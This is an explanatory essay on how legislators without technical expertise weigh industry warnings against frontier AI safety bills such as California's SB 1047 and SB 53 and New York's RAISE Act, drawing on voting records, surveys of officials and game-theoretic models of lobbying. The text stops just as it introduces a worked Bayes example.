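# How legislators without technical expertise weigh industry opposition to AI safety bills

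## The bills, the decision-makers and the claim to be tested

AI safety bills are proposed laws that aim to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators usually define a frontier model by the computing power or money used to train it. The term "AI safety bills" here excludes bills on deepfakes, privacy or algorithmic discrimination. Since 2024, several American states have considered safety bills, and in each debate some AI companies, investors or trade groups have warned that the bill would do serious damage. The officials who vote on or sign these bills have to decide how much weight to give these warnings.

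Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, offered a guess about how they decide. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made the developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans. In KQED's *California Blinks* (2024), a report on the veto, Kousser admitted to lacking the technical capacity to predict exactly what the bill would have done to the industry, and added that many people in Sacramento, the state capital, lacked it too. Perhaps they heard "so many industry voices saying this particular bill is dangerous", with a possible chilling effect, and concluded that "maybe the safer step is just vetoing". The remark contains four claims, each resting on the one before:

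1. Officials cannot predict what a safety bill will do.
2. They hear many voices from the industry call it dangerous.
3. Unable to tell whether the voices are right, they treat rejecting the bill as the cautious choice.
4. The bill fails.

Any step in this chain could fail. A lawmaker who knows no machine learning may still have technical capacity, meaning the ability to judge technical claims without relying on the parties affected, through staff and advisers. The industry may be divided. Caution could also favor the bill, since a safety bill is itself a precaution, and someone who can't estimate its cost probably can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe either. A bill that meets heavy opposition may pass in a weaker form instead of failing.

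Kousser's remark was a comment to a reporter, hedged with "maybe", so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out theory. In the same KQED report, Kousser also suggested that Newsom was thinking about how people would judge the decision five or ten years on. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI companies, gave a blunter explanation: the biggest firms have grown so rich that few American politicians will take them on. Neither of these explanations requires the governor to be ignorant. A veto after loud industry opposition fits all three accounts, so we can't tell from the veto alone which is right.

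### Legislators pass bills and governors sign them

Only a governor can veto, and Kousser was explaining a veto. Legislators had already made their own decision about SB 1047, several times over.

A California bill is introduced by a member of one house, which for SB 1047 was Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. It goes first to policy committees, whose staff write an analysis and often propose amendments. If it would cost the state money, it also goes to an appropriations committee. Then the whole house votes. The second house repeats the sequence, and if it changes the text, the first house has to vote on the new version. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill (Newsom had a month to decide on SB 1047). Two-thirds of the members of each house can override a veto.

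LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records that the Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024, with seven of the forty senators absent, and that two Assembly committees then approved it: privacy by 8 to 0 on 18 June and judiciary by 9 to 1 on 2 July. The final votes, on the amended text, were 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

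So a majority of legislators, hearing industry objections, did not take the supposedly safer step. The 32–1 vote is limited evidence, however, because it was on an early text. By the end of August the noes in the Senate had risen from one to nine, even though Wiener had by then dropped some of the bill's strongest provisions. The opposition campaign may have moved a minority of senators, or some of the seven senators who missed the first vote may have disliked the bill all along, and roll calls don't record reasons.

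Legislators with doubts can also vote yes and leave the hard question to the governor, who decides last and cannot pass it on. Kousser's conjecture might therefore hold for governors but not for legislators, or it might hold for legislators at an earlier, less visible stage, when they are agreeing to amendments or deciding whether to write a bill at all. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's design, chiefly its focus on the largest models, and did not say he was unable to judge it.

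New York's governor can sign a bill, veto it, or negotiate changes to it as a condition of signing. The legislature enacts those changes afterwards through a chapter amendment. This gives opponents another chance to press their case after the legislature has passed the bill.

### What the bills ask of developers

Most frontier safety bills draw on the same few measures: a written safety plan, incident reports to the government, outside audits and legal liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the June hearing, describes SB 1047 at a stage when it included all four. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol naming the tests it would run and the conditions under which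 it would shut the model down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pass an outside audit. The state's Attorney General could sue once harm had occurred or was imminent, and seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost (excluding labor) for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

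The threshold was about ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time. This matters for Kousser's first claim because in June 2024 nobody had built a model that the bill would have covered, so the companies that predicted its effects were forecasting too. They knew far more than legislators about training and testing models, but they had no more experience than anyone else of working under such a law.

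These are the main bills so far:

- September 2024, California SB 1047: Newsom vetoed it after both houses had passed it.
- September 2025, California SB 53: Newsom signed this successor bill, which Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, summarizes as requiring transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, with civil penalties; lobbying had weakened it on the way, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.
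- December 2025, New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act): the governor signed it on the 19th and signed a follow-up bill revising it on 27 March 2026, by the dates in Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).
- June 2026, the Great American AI Act: two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft for comment, as the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) announced.
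- July 2026, Illinois SB 315: the governor signed it on the 6th, and Steptoe lists annual independent audits and 72-hour incident reports among its duties.
- December 2026, California AB 1, SB 27 and others: members introduced them on the 7th, the first day of the new session.

The federal draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, a federal override of state law known as preemption. In return, it would set national rules for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including published safety frameworks, audits by licensed outside bodies and penalties of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). As of December 2026, nobody had formally introduced the draft.

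The newest California bills go much further than SB 1047. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers and let the state's emergency office order a company to suspend a model's training or release. SB 27 would let the same office limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), who endorses both bills in *RTFB*, writes that slowing progress in capabilities is "the point" of SB 27, and also lists SB 11, an outright moratorium.

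That changes the kind of warning legislators will have to weigh. SB 1047's backers could deny that the bill would slow development, but SB 27's backers would have to concede at least some delay and argue that it is worth having. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports that the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Any bill that passes will go to a new governor, Xavier Becerra.

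### Who the industry voices are

"Industry" here includes at least four groups with different things to lose. Large developers train the models and would bear the duties directly. Venture investors own stakes in many young companies and care about what those companies might become. Start-ups mostly build on other firms' models, and few would reach a $100 million threshold. Trade groups speak for their members, which lets a company oppose a bill without being named.

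AI companies and investors were divided over SB 1047. Gluck (2024) noted in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI was among the bill's Silicon Valley opponents. Wiener told KQED that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz was one of the most vocal opponents. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called the final version imperfect but a promising first step.

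In its official register for the June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 39 organizations in support, including the bill's three sponsors, and 19 flatly opposed. The supporters included AI start-ups such as Elicit, investors such as Mythos Ventures, research groups and a large labor union. No frontier developer appeared among the opponents under its own name. Most opponents were business associations, some from industries far removed from AI, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association.

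In June, twice as many names were listed for the bill as against it. Counting names is a poor way to judge support, though. Many of the supporters were tiny, and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, so a good part of the opposition list may represent a single opinion. The count still casts some doubt on Kousser's second claim. If officials thought the industry opposed the bill, then either the opponents' size and standing must have influenced them more than their number did, or the balance shifted over the summer.

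The industry has also split over later bills. At an Illinois hearing on a bill that would make developers publish safety and child-protection plans, a representative of Anthropic told lawmakers that companies building the most powerful systems have an obligation to do it safely. The American Innovators Network, an industry group, warned at the same hearing that differing state rules would kill start-ups, according to Axios' *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails*. Positions can also differ between clauses of the same bill. Many in the industry want the federal preemption in the Great American AI Act, but the trade group NetChoice attacked the draft's audits as a threat to trade secrets, the Washington Examiner reported. In December 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments would need to define the safe frontier of AI development in law during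 2027. Newsweek quoted him alongside the new California bills.

### Chilling effects, deference and persuasion

Kousser's phrase "chilling effect" can mean two things in this debate. Industry groups use it for a chilling effect on development, in which firms do less research, invest less or hold back releases because they fear legal liability. There is also a chilling effect on regulation, in which lawmakers drop a measure, weaken it or never propose it because they expect opposition or retaliation. If Kousser is right, a warning about a chilling effect on development is enough to cause one on regulation, whether or not the warning is true.

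A second distinction, between deference and persuasion, matters more for judging the lawmakers. Officials defer when they adopt someone's conclusion because of who holds it, without assessing the reasons, and they are persuaded when they assess the reasons and find them good. An official who votes against a bill after hearing from industry may have done either. The official may also have taken a cue, which means following a trusted colleague, expert or group in deciding how to vote, or may not believe industry's warning but fear the people giving it.

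Industry opposition to SB 1047 clearly persuaded legislative staff on one point. An early version of the bill let developers avoid most of its duties if they certified, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the objection, agreed with it, and recommended removing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks. The Chamber is unlikely to have wanted that change. The same staff rejected the wider complaint about the bill, writing that its requirements "are not onerous".

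An official who was deferring to the bill's opponents would have given a lot of weight to their number and prestige, and little to the bill's wording. Even if an amendment fully met a stated objection, that official would not have changed position until the objector announced a change of mind. An official open to persuasion should respond to the amendment itself.

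## What legislators know about AI and who advises them

Kousser's first claim was that officials in Sacramento could not predict what SB 1047 would do. Very few of them could have done so without help. But legislators also vote on hospital finance, pesticides and earthquake codes without being experts, and they manage by relying on staff, committee analyses and the people who testify. Their technical capacity depends on how good and independent that help is.

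### Time, staff and turnover

Many state legislators have another job. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' own association, groups legislatures as full-time, part-time or in between. Its *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* gives averages for each group from 2014 and 2015. Members in the full-time group spent the equivalent of 84 percent of a full-time job on legislative work, earned about $82,000 a year and shared a staff of 1,250. Members in the part-time group spent 57 percent, earned about $18,000 and shared a staff of 160. Individual states differ by more than these averages. When NCSL counted staff in 2021, New York, California and Pennsylvania each employed between 2,000 and 3,000 people. For California's 120 legislators, that is at least sixteen staff each. New Hampshire has fewer than 300 staff for its 424 legislators.

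Legislative professionalism is usually measured with political scientist Peverill Squire's index, which divides a legislature's member pay, staff per member and days in session by the figures for Congress and averages the three. A legislature that matched Congress on all three would score 1. *A Squire Index Update* (Squire, 2023) ranks California first for 2021, at 0.732. New York scored 0.699, Illinois 0.331 and New Hampshire, which came last, 0.062. The median was 0.235. The pandemic lengthened some sessions in 2020 and probably inflated a few of these scores, but California still comes first on pay and staff alone.

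So Kousser was talking about the best-equipped state legislature in the country. If members there can't work out what a frontier safety bill will do, members in South Dakota, whose legislature has fewer than 100 staff, are unlikely to manage it. But the index measures resources, which are only loosely related to expertise, and it counts a press secretary the same as an engineer. Research that Squire reviews still suggests that better-resourced legislatures copy fewer bills from elsewhere, rely less on executive-branch officials to draft them, and adopt more complex regulation. Governors also veto fewer of their bills, so the veto of SB 1047 was slightly unusual.

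Policy committee staff do most of the technical checking in California. On SB 1047, the Assembly privacy committee's staff accepted the Chamber of Commerce's objection about testing, which anyone could have checked by reading the bill carefully, with no knowledge of machine learning. A prediction that investment will leave the state is much harder to check, and a computer scientist on the staff wouldn't help much, because the prediction is about what companies will do.

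Term limits remove experience that the Squire index doesn't measure. Since 2012 California has limited new members to a total of twelve years across both houses, while New York has no limit. Kousser wrote a 2005 book on the subject, *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism*. A common worry is that lobbyists retain knowledge that the legislature loses when members leave. Long service may matter less for frontier AI so far, because a member who arrived in December 2022 has seen nearly the whole debate.

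A few legislators can check technical claims for themselves. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, has a master's degree in computer science, while Wiener is a lawyer. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an online post, roughly surveys Congress by using one AI model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Only about 20 members seemed to take the prospect seriously, and the search found nothing substantial on AI from 151. Three of the members most worried about safety had technical training: Bill Foster, a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s; Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree; and Don Beyer, who was studying for a master's in machine learning at 75.

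The post concludes that those who know the technology fear it. Three people are weak evidence for that, and Jay Obernolte doesn't fit the pattern. He has a master's degree in artificial intelligence but is missing from the post's list of 20, and he co-wrote the draft Great American AI Act, which would preempt state rules. Expertise helps a member test an industry warning, but it doesn't determine how the member will vote.

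### What lawmakers report about themselves

The most useful survey of state legislators is small and, for this subject, old. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reported the results in January 2026, but the invitations went out in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. Of the 7,355 legislators invited, about 2 percent responded, representing 129 offices in 44 states, with none in California. Aides could answer for their members.

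One survey question comes close to testing Kousser's third claim, that rejection looks like the cautious choice. It asked legislators whether it is too soon to regulate AI because "we don't know enough about it yet" or whether the risks of waiting are too large. Sixty-five percent rejected the first view and chose to start regulating now, with no significant difference between the parties. The margin of error for a random sample of this size is about eight points, but a bigger concern is that the 2 percent of legislators who answered a survey on AI may differ from the rest. The question also named no bill, and respondents answered it without anyone warning them that a particular bill would wreck the industry.

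Surveys of local officials found something similar. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023. Only 30 percent felt informed enough to make decisions about AI in their jobs, and 52 percent felt inadequately informed. Yet support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent between the two surveys, so some officials must have supported regulation while feeling unready to decide on it. Most didn't expect to make decisions about AI soon, which makes it easier to support regulation.

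Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators to rank seven groups, including private companies, academics, advocacy groups and the public, by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, the largest party gap in the rankings. Democrats ranked academics second on average and Republicans ranked them third, though both parties put them second on ethical and social questions. The same warning from industry would therefore probably influence Republican legislators more than Democratic ones. This difference does little to explain the outcome of SB 1047, since Democrats held both houses and the governorship.

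The same researchers compared hearings on AI bills that became law. In Colorado in 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed or tried to rewrite a bill on AI in insurance pricing, while twelve civil rights and consumer groups backed it. No academics testified, and the vote split on party lines. A year later, six academics testified on a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition, and all supported it. Only two industry witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it. The academics' testimony may explain the Republican votes, but so may the weak industry opposition or the bill's focus on police and schools instead of private firms.

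Sometimes the interested party supports regulation. In 2019 Idaho passed a law requiring transparency in the algorithms that courts use to decide whom to release before trial. The director of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds, gave legislators technical help and was central to drafting the law. The algorithms compete with those companies, which lose business when courts release people without bail.

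More recent surveys provide less data. The news service Gongwer and its polling partner Werth asked Ohio legislators six questions about AI in March 2026, and 40 answered, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*. Among Democrats, 73 percent wanted federal regulation, 7 percent wanted state regulation, and 20 percent were undecided. Among Republicans, 28 percent wanted federal regulation, 40 percent wanted state regulation, 24 percent were undecided, and 8 percent opposed any regulation. These percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 8 percent is two people. Across both parties, about a fifth were undecided about who should regulate AI.

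Congressional aides seem more settled on that point. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 percent wanted a mix of federal and state rules. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, which covers the same survey, adds that 37 percent wanted federal rules only. Neither result measures how much the aides know about AI, but their average age was 27, which suggests that few have had time for a career in it.

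Policymakers also consult AI. In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, 27 percent said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*. AI ranked level with experts and web searches. An aide who asks a chatbot about a frontier safety bill is probably using a product made by a company the bill would regulate.

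### Witnesses at the Senate's AI hearings

Hearings are the most visible way for legislators to learn about AI, and what they hear depends on who testifies. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight, totaling 15 hours and 21 witnesses, that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by profession, then marked passages of testimony one to six lines long and grouped them by theme, looking for ideas about AI that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated.

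Three claims stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must stay ahead of China. Each makes industry warnings about a safety bill easier to believe. If AI is going to cure diseases, delaying it means more people die, and if its development is inevitable, a law only changes who builds it.

Leach's best evidence shows a qualification getting lost between two hearings. At the first, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he hoped AI would one day help with climate change and cancer, but added that current systems couldn't. At the second, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

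The claim that senators took these ideas from industry is harder to show. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker could not have taken it from Dally's testimony. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has called for a pause in development. Leach gives examples of each theme but doesn't count how often it came up, and there is no comparison set of hearings without industry witnesses.

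Industry's share of the witnesses is also less clear than Leach suggests. The text counts ten of sixteen witnesses as industry, but the list of witnesses has 21 names. Eight are listed simply as members of the tech industry. Another five have past or present industry ties, and they include three critics of how the companies develop AI: Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a former OpenAI employee, William Saunders.

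Senators who accepted the industry's picture of AI were still willing to regulate it. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to get a license. Altman had recommended licensing at the first hearing, so the senators may still have been following industry, but toward more regulation. In 2023 some of the companies that later opposed state bills were asking for rules.

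Much of the Senate's education on AI happened in private. *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) describes nine "Insight Forums" in late 2023, each with 20 or more experts from companies, universities, unions, the military and elsewhere. The audience was limited to senators and staff.

### Congress's own experts

Congress used to have a research office for questions like these, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it in 1972, and it produced some 750 reports over 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Committee leaders requested the studies, and a board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. A full study could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The OTA could gather outside specialists, including those from industry, and publish its own independent judgment. But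 a study often took more than a year, which is too long for legislators who have to vote within months.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. The OTA's balanced board had not protected it from charges of bias. In the 1980s, the office's doubts about President Reagan's missile defense program had angered many Republicans.

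The law that set up the OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it. A House committee approved $6 million for this in 2019 (Behrens, 2019, *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*), and 34 House Democrats asked for the same sum in May 2025 (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025). The office cost $22 million in its last year, or about $45 million in today's money, and one policy analyst told Transformer that an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million. An earlier revival bill was also meant to speed up the office's work (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*). The latest attempt is a bipartisan bill, which Will (2026) reported on 2 November 2026 in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*.

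Two surviving offices give Congress some technical advice. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions in confidence and writes background papers, but it doesn't recommend how to vote. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programs, and in 2019 it set up a science and technology assessment team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called the team "better than nothing". No law makes the team permanent. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would do so, and the commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a congressional science adviser to direct questions to the right office. Both were still drafts without sponsors in July 2026.

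Staff know they are short of such help. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress* reported that 81 percent of senior aides surveyed called access to good nonpartisan expertise within the legislative branch very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with it. The 2024 edition found signs of improvement between 2022 and 2023. Companies can afford to fill the gap. Transformer puts the combined 2025 lobbying spending of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at $48.5 million across all subjects, slightly more than the OTA's last annual budget in today's money.

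All these offices work for Congress. State legislators can read what they publish but can't commission work from them, so they depend more on their own nonpartisan staff. In experiments, such staff persuaded legislators but lobbyists did not.

### Fellows and who pays for them

Fellowships put scientists into legislative offices, usually for a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the best-known program in Washington, and California has one through the California Council on Science and Technology. In August 2023 the AAAS recruited Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher who had spent two decades at NASA, for a six-person "rapid response" group on AI. Wagstaff arrived in Washington 15 days after interviewing. In Senator Mark Kelly's office, Wagstaff analyzed AI bills, met with companies and constituents, and drafted a bill on consumer AI literacy. The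 AAAS had only 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings.

A fellow working in a legislator's office can point out errors in a lobbyist's briefing, but the fellow's own funding can raise doubts about bias. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had helped to fund the AAAS's AI group. The Horizon Fellowship, which places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies, got much of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Critics accused the fellowship of filling Washington with people who shared that concern. Neither the funding nor the criticism shows that any fellow gave slanted advice, but an aide who wants a neutral reading of a safety bill may have trouble finding an adviser whom both sides would accept. Kosar regards these fellowships as broadly good, but asked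 Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it could hire people itself.

### The experts Newsom appointed

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that three academics would help the state work out how to regulate frontier models. They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and issued its final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June.

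Safety advocates had reason to be wary of the group. Li had written in *Fortune* in August 2024 that SB 1047 would harm American AI, and the start-up she co-founded, World Labs, had money from Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's most vocal opponents. Chayes had spent more than twenty years at Microsoft. The governor had just rejected the bill when he chose all three.

Yet the group called for more public disclosure by developers, outside evaluation of their models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It also cited the tobacco and oil industries, where companies had known more than the public about the harm they were doing. These connections made the group's advice harder for companies to dismiss than the same advice from a safety organization would have been. The group took no position on any bill, but in July 2025 Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around its recommendations.

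This sequence fits Kousser's account fairly well: a governor unsure whom to believe turns down a bill, gets independent advice, and then signs one. It fits at least as well with a governor who wanted a milder bill all along and picked advisers likely to propose one. Either way, about nine months after the veto, the group gave legislators a public document they could compare with the industry's predictions. They had no comparable document when they voted on SB 1047.

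## How much a warning from an interested party should change a legislator's mind

A legislator with no independent report to consult can still learn something from a warning, even one from people with money at stake. Lobbyists sometimes change officials' positions by giving them information, according to *How Lobbying Matters*, a review of recent research. Since the early 1980s, economists and political scientists have modeled the separate question of whether officials should let that information change their positions. The listener in these models is sensible but uninformed, which is roughly how Kousser described legislators in Sacramento.

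### Cheap talk

Many warnings about bills are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making them and the listener cannot verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A sender knows a fact that the receiver doesn't, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ and each understands the other's incentives, the sender never conveys the fact exactly, and the receiver learns at most which of several ranges it falls in.

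Suppose that a developer knows how much damage a bill would do on a scale from 0 to 100, and that legislators consider every score equally likely. Legislators want to cut the bill back by as many points as the damage, but the developer wants them to cut 10 points more. If legislators took its word, a developer who knew the damage was 30 would report 40. Legislators would learn to subtract 10, the developer would learn to add 20, and soon legislators could infer nothing about the damage from the reported number.

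The developer can still credibly tell legislators whether the damage is below or above 30. Legislators then cut the bill by the midpoint of the reported range, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". A developer who knows the damage is exactly 30 wants a cut of 40, which is equally far from both. If the damage is below 30, the developer wants a cut closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to lie.

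As the gap between the two sides widens, the developer's message gets vaguer. With a gap of 5 points, the developer could convey three grades of damage (under 13, 13 to 47, and over 47), but it could convey nothing once the gap reached 25. The grades are widest at the top of the scale, so a word like "dangerous" could mean that a bill would do a fair amount of damage or that it would wreck the industry, and legislators would have trouble learning which.

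*Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) reviews earlier experiments with a single sender and reports that senders have repeatedly revealed more than the model predicts. A legislator who dismissed every industry warning would therefore probably lose some information, though professional lobbyists may be more willing to exaggerate than laboratory volunteers.

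### When spending money makes a warning credible

An expensive campaign is evidence for a warning if its sponsor would pay for it only when the warning was true. Suppose a developer knows whether a bill would cost it $10 million or $100 million, and a campaign that would stop the bill costs $30 million. The developer would pay for the campaign only if it faced the $100 million loss, so legislators can infer the larger loss from the campaign's existence, whatever its advertisements claim. A $5 million campaign would be worth running in either case, so legislators would learn nothing from it. *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)* (Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet, 2014) proves that one well-known model can also have an intermediate outcome, in which lobbying separates strong cases from weak ones only some of the time.

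A developer's losses from a bill often don't rise and fall with the public's. A bill might cost a developer $100 million because it stops the release of a profitable but dangerous model, and the developer would fight that bill as hard as one that did real damage to the state. The amount AI companies spend on lobbying shows that they have a lot at stake, but not that the bills they oppose are bad.

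### Facts that legislators can check

Legislators can verify some of what they hear. For example, a developer who says audits would cost $20 million can show them the auditor's quote. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied parties who can withhold information but can't fake it, because it is verifiable.

A shrewd legislator takes an interested party's silence as a sign that its evidence would not help its case. Suppose several developers could each document what a bill would cost them. The developer with the highest costs has a strong incentive to publish the figure. Legislators then assume that the others have lower costs, so the developer with the next highest costs publishes too, and so on down the list. This inference works only if legislators know what evidence each developer could have provided.

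Rivalry between informants can help less knowledgeable legislators. As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the result, if somebody wants the truth known, whatever it is, all of it should come out. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are opposed enough, the decision-maker may need no prior knowledge.

Frontier AI bills often fail to meet this condition because the two sides have different information. If a developer's compliance costs are low, a safety group would want to say so, but it can't see the developer's accounts. Even in simple experiments where participants can withhold the truth but can't lie, they withhold some of it. In the studies that Albertazzi and colleagues review, adding a competitor brings out more of the truth, but not all of it.

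Filings with federal agencies suggest how much checkable material companies volunteer. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, but the difference came from laws, government documents and websites, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much research they cited.

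Officials usually have less evidence for checking a comment from a company than one from a university. But a comment with many citations can still be wrong, and an engineer who has run safety tests may know things that nobody has published.

### Rival experts and penalties for lying

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested rival experts in a laboratory with 324 students. The students had a minute to answer each two-choice math problem, winning 50 cents if they were right and losing 50 cents if they were wrong. Two students, picked at random for each problem, saw the correct answer and recommended an answer to the rest. One of the two earned money if the listeners answered correctly, and the other earned money if they answered incorrectly. The listeners didn't know which adviser had which incentive.

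Rivalry alone helped mainly when the two experts agreed, because they very rarely both lied. A penalty for lying made the experts much more truthful, and a $1 penalty worked about as well as a $15 one. Checking their statements without penalizing lies did not significantly affect their honesty.

In some rounds the experts could exchange reasons. The expert who gained from wrong answers still lied every time, but the listeners did better, apparently because they could judge the reasons for themselves. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) reports from the same experiments that reasons or penalties could bring weaker math students level with stronger ones, but were less effective at bringing performance on hard problems up to the level of easy ones. The Chamber of Commerce's objection to SB 1047's certification clause was like an easy problem, while a forecast about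 investment leaving California is more like a hard one.

Hearing from a second expert doesn't always help a decision-maker. Albertazzi and colleagues ran an experiment in which a decision-maker had to guess whether a hidden number was positive or negative. One sender always wanted the guess to be positive, the other always wanted it to be negative, and lies cost more the further they were from the truth. Decision-makers were on average no better informed with two senders than with one, and total spending on lies roughly doubled. These decision-makers knew what each sender wanted, and both senders knew the number. A legislator hearing from a developer and a safety group about a bill's effects has neither advantage.

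Legislatures have weak penalties for false warnings. A witness who lies under oath about test results risks prosecution, but a wrong forecast isn't perjury if the witness believed it. The oath may not make a claim much more persuasive either. *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan 2010) reports a large number of experiments, many of them in national surveys, in which describing a claim as testimony to Congress or a court rarely changed how people responded to it. Legislators, who hear testimony regularly, might react differently.

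A lobbyist's reputation probably matters more. Boudreau and McCubbins picked new experts for every problem so that nobody could build a reputation, whereas lobbyists return to the same offices each year and need people there to trust them. But a wrong forecast hurts a lobbyist's reputation only if somebody sees it fail. If a warning stops a bill, nobody finds out what the bill would have done, so the lobbyists who succeed most often are the hardest to prove wrong.

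Legislators can always investigate for themselves, but that takes time. Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, models politicians who weigh the effort of investigating against the benefit of re-election, and who would prefer to rely on lobbyists. A later comment on that model, *Lobbying when the Decisionmaker can acquire independent information* (1997), argued that lobbying doesn't always fully replace a politician's own inquiries. Few voters follow the details of computing thresholds, so checking a claim about those thresholds probably does little to help a legislator get re-elected.

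### How far one objection should move a legislator

A legislator who can neither check a warning nor punish a false one can still ask how likely the group would be to give the same warning if the bill were harmless. The legislator can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the bill is seriously harmful to the public. This means multiplying the odds of serious harm before the warning by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if the bill is harmful divided by its probability if the bill is harmless. The figures in the following example are invented.

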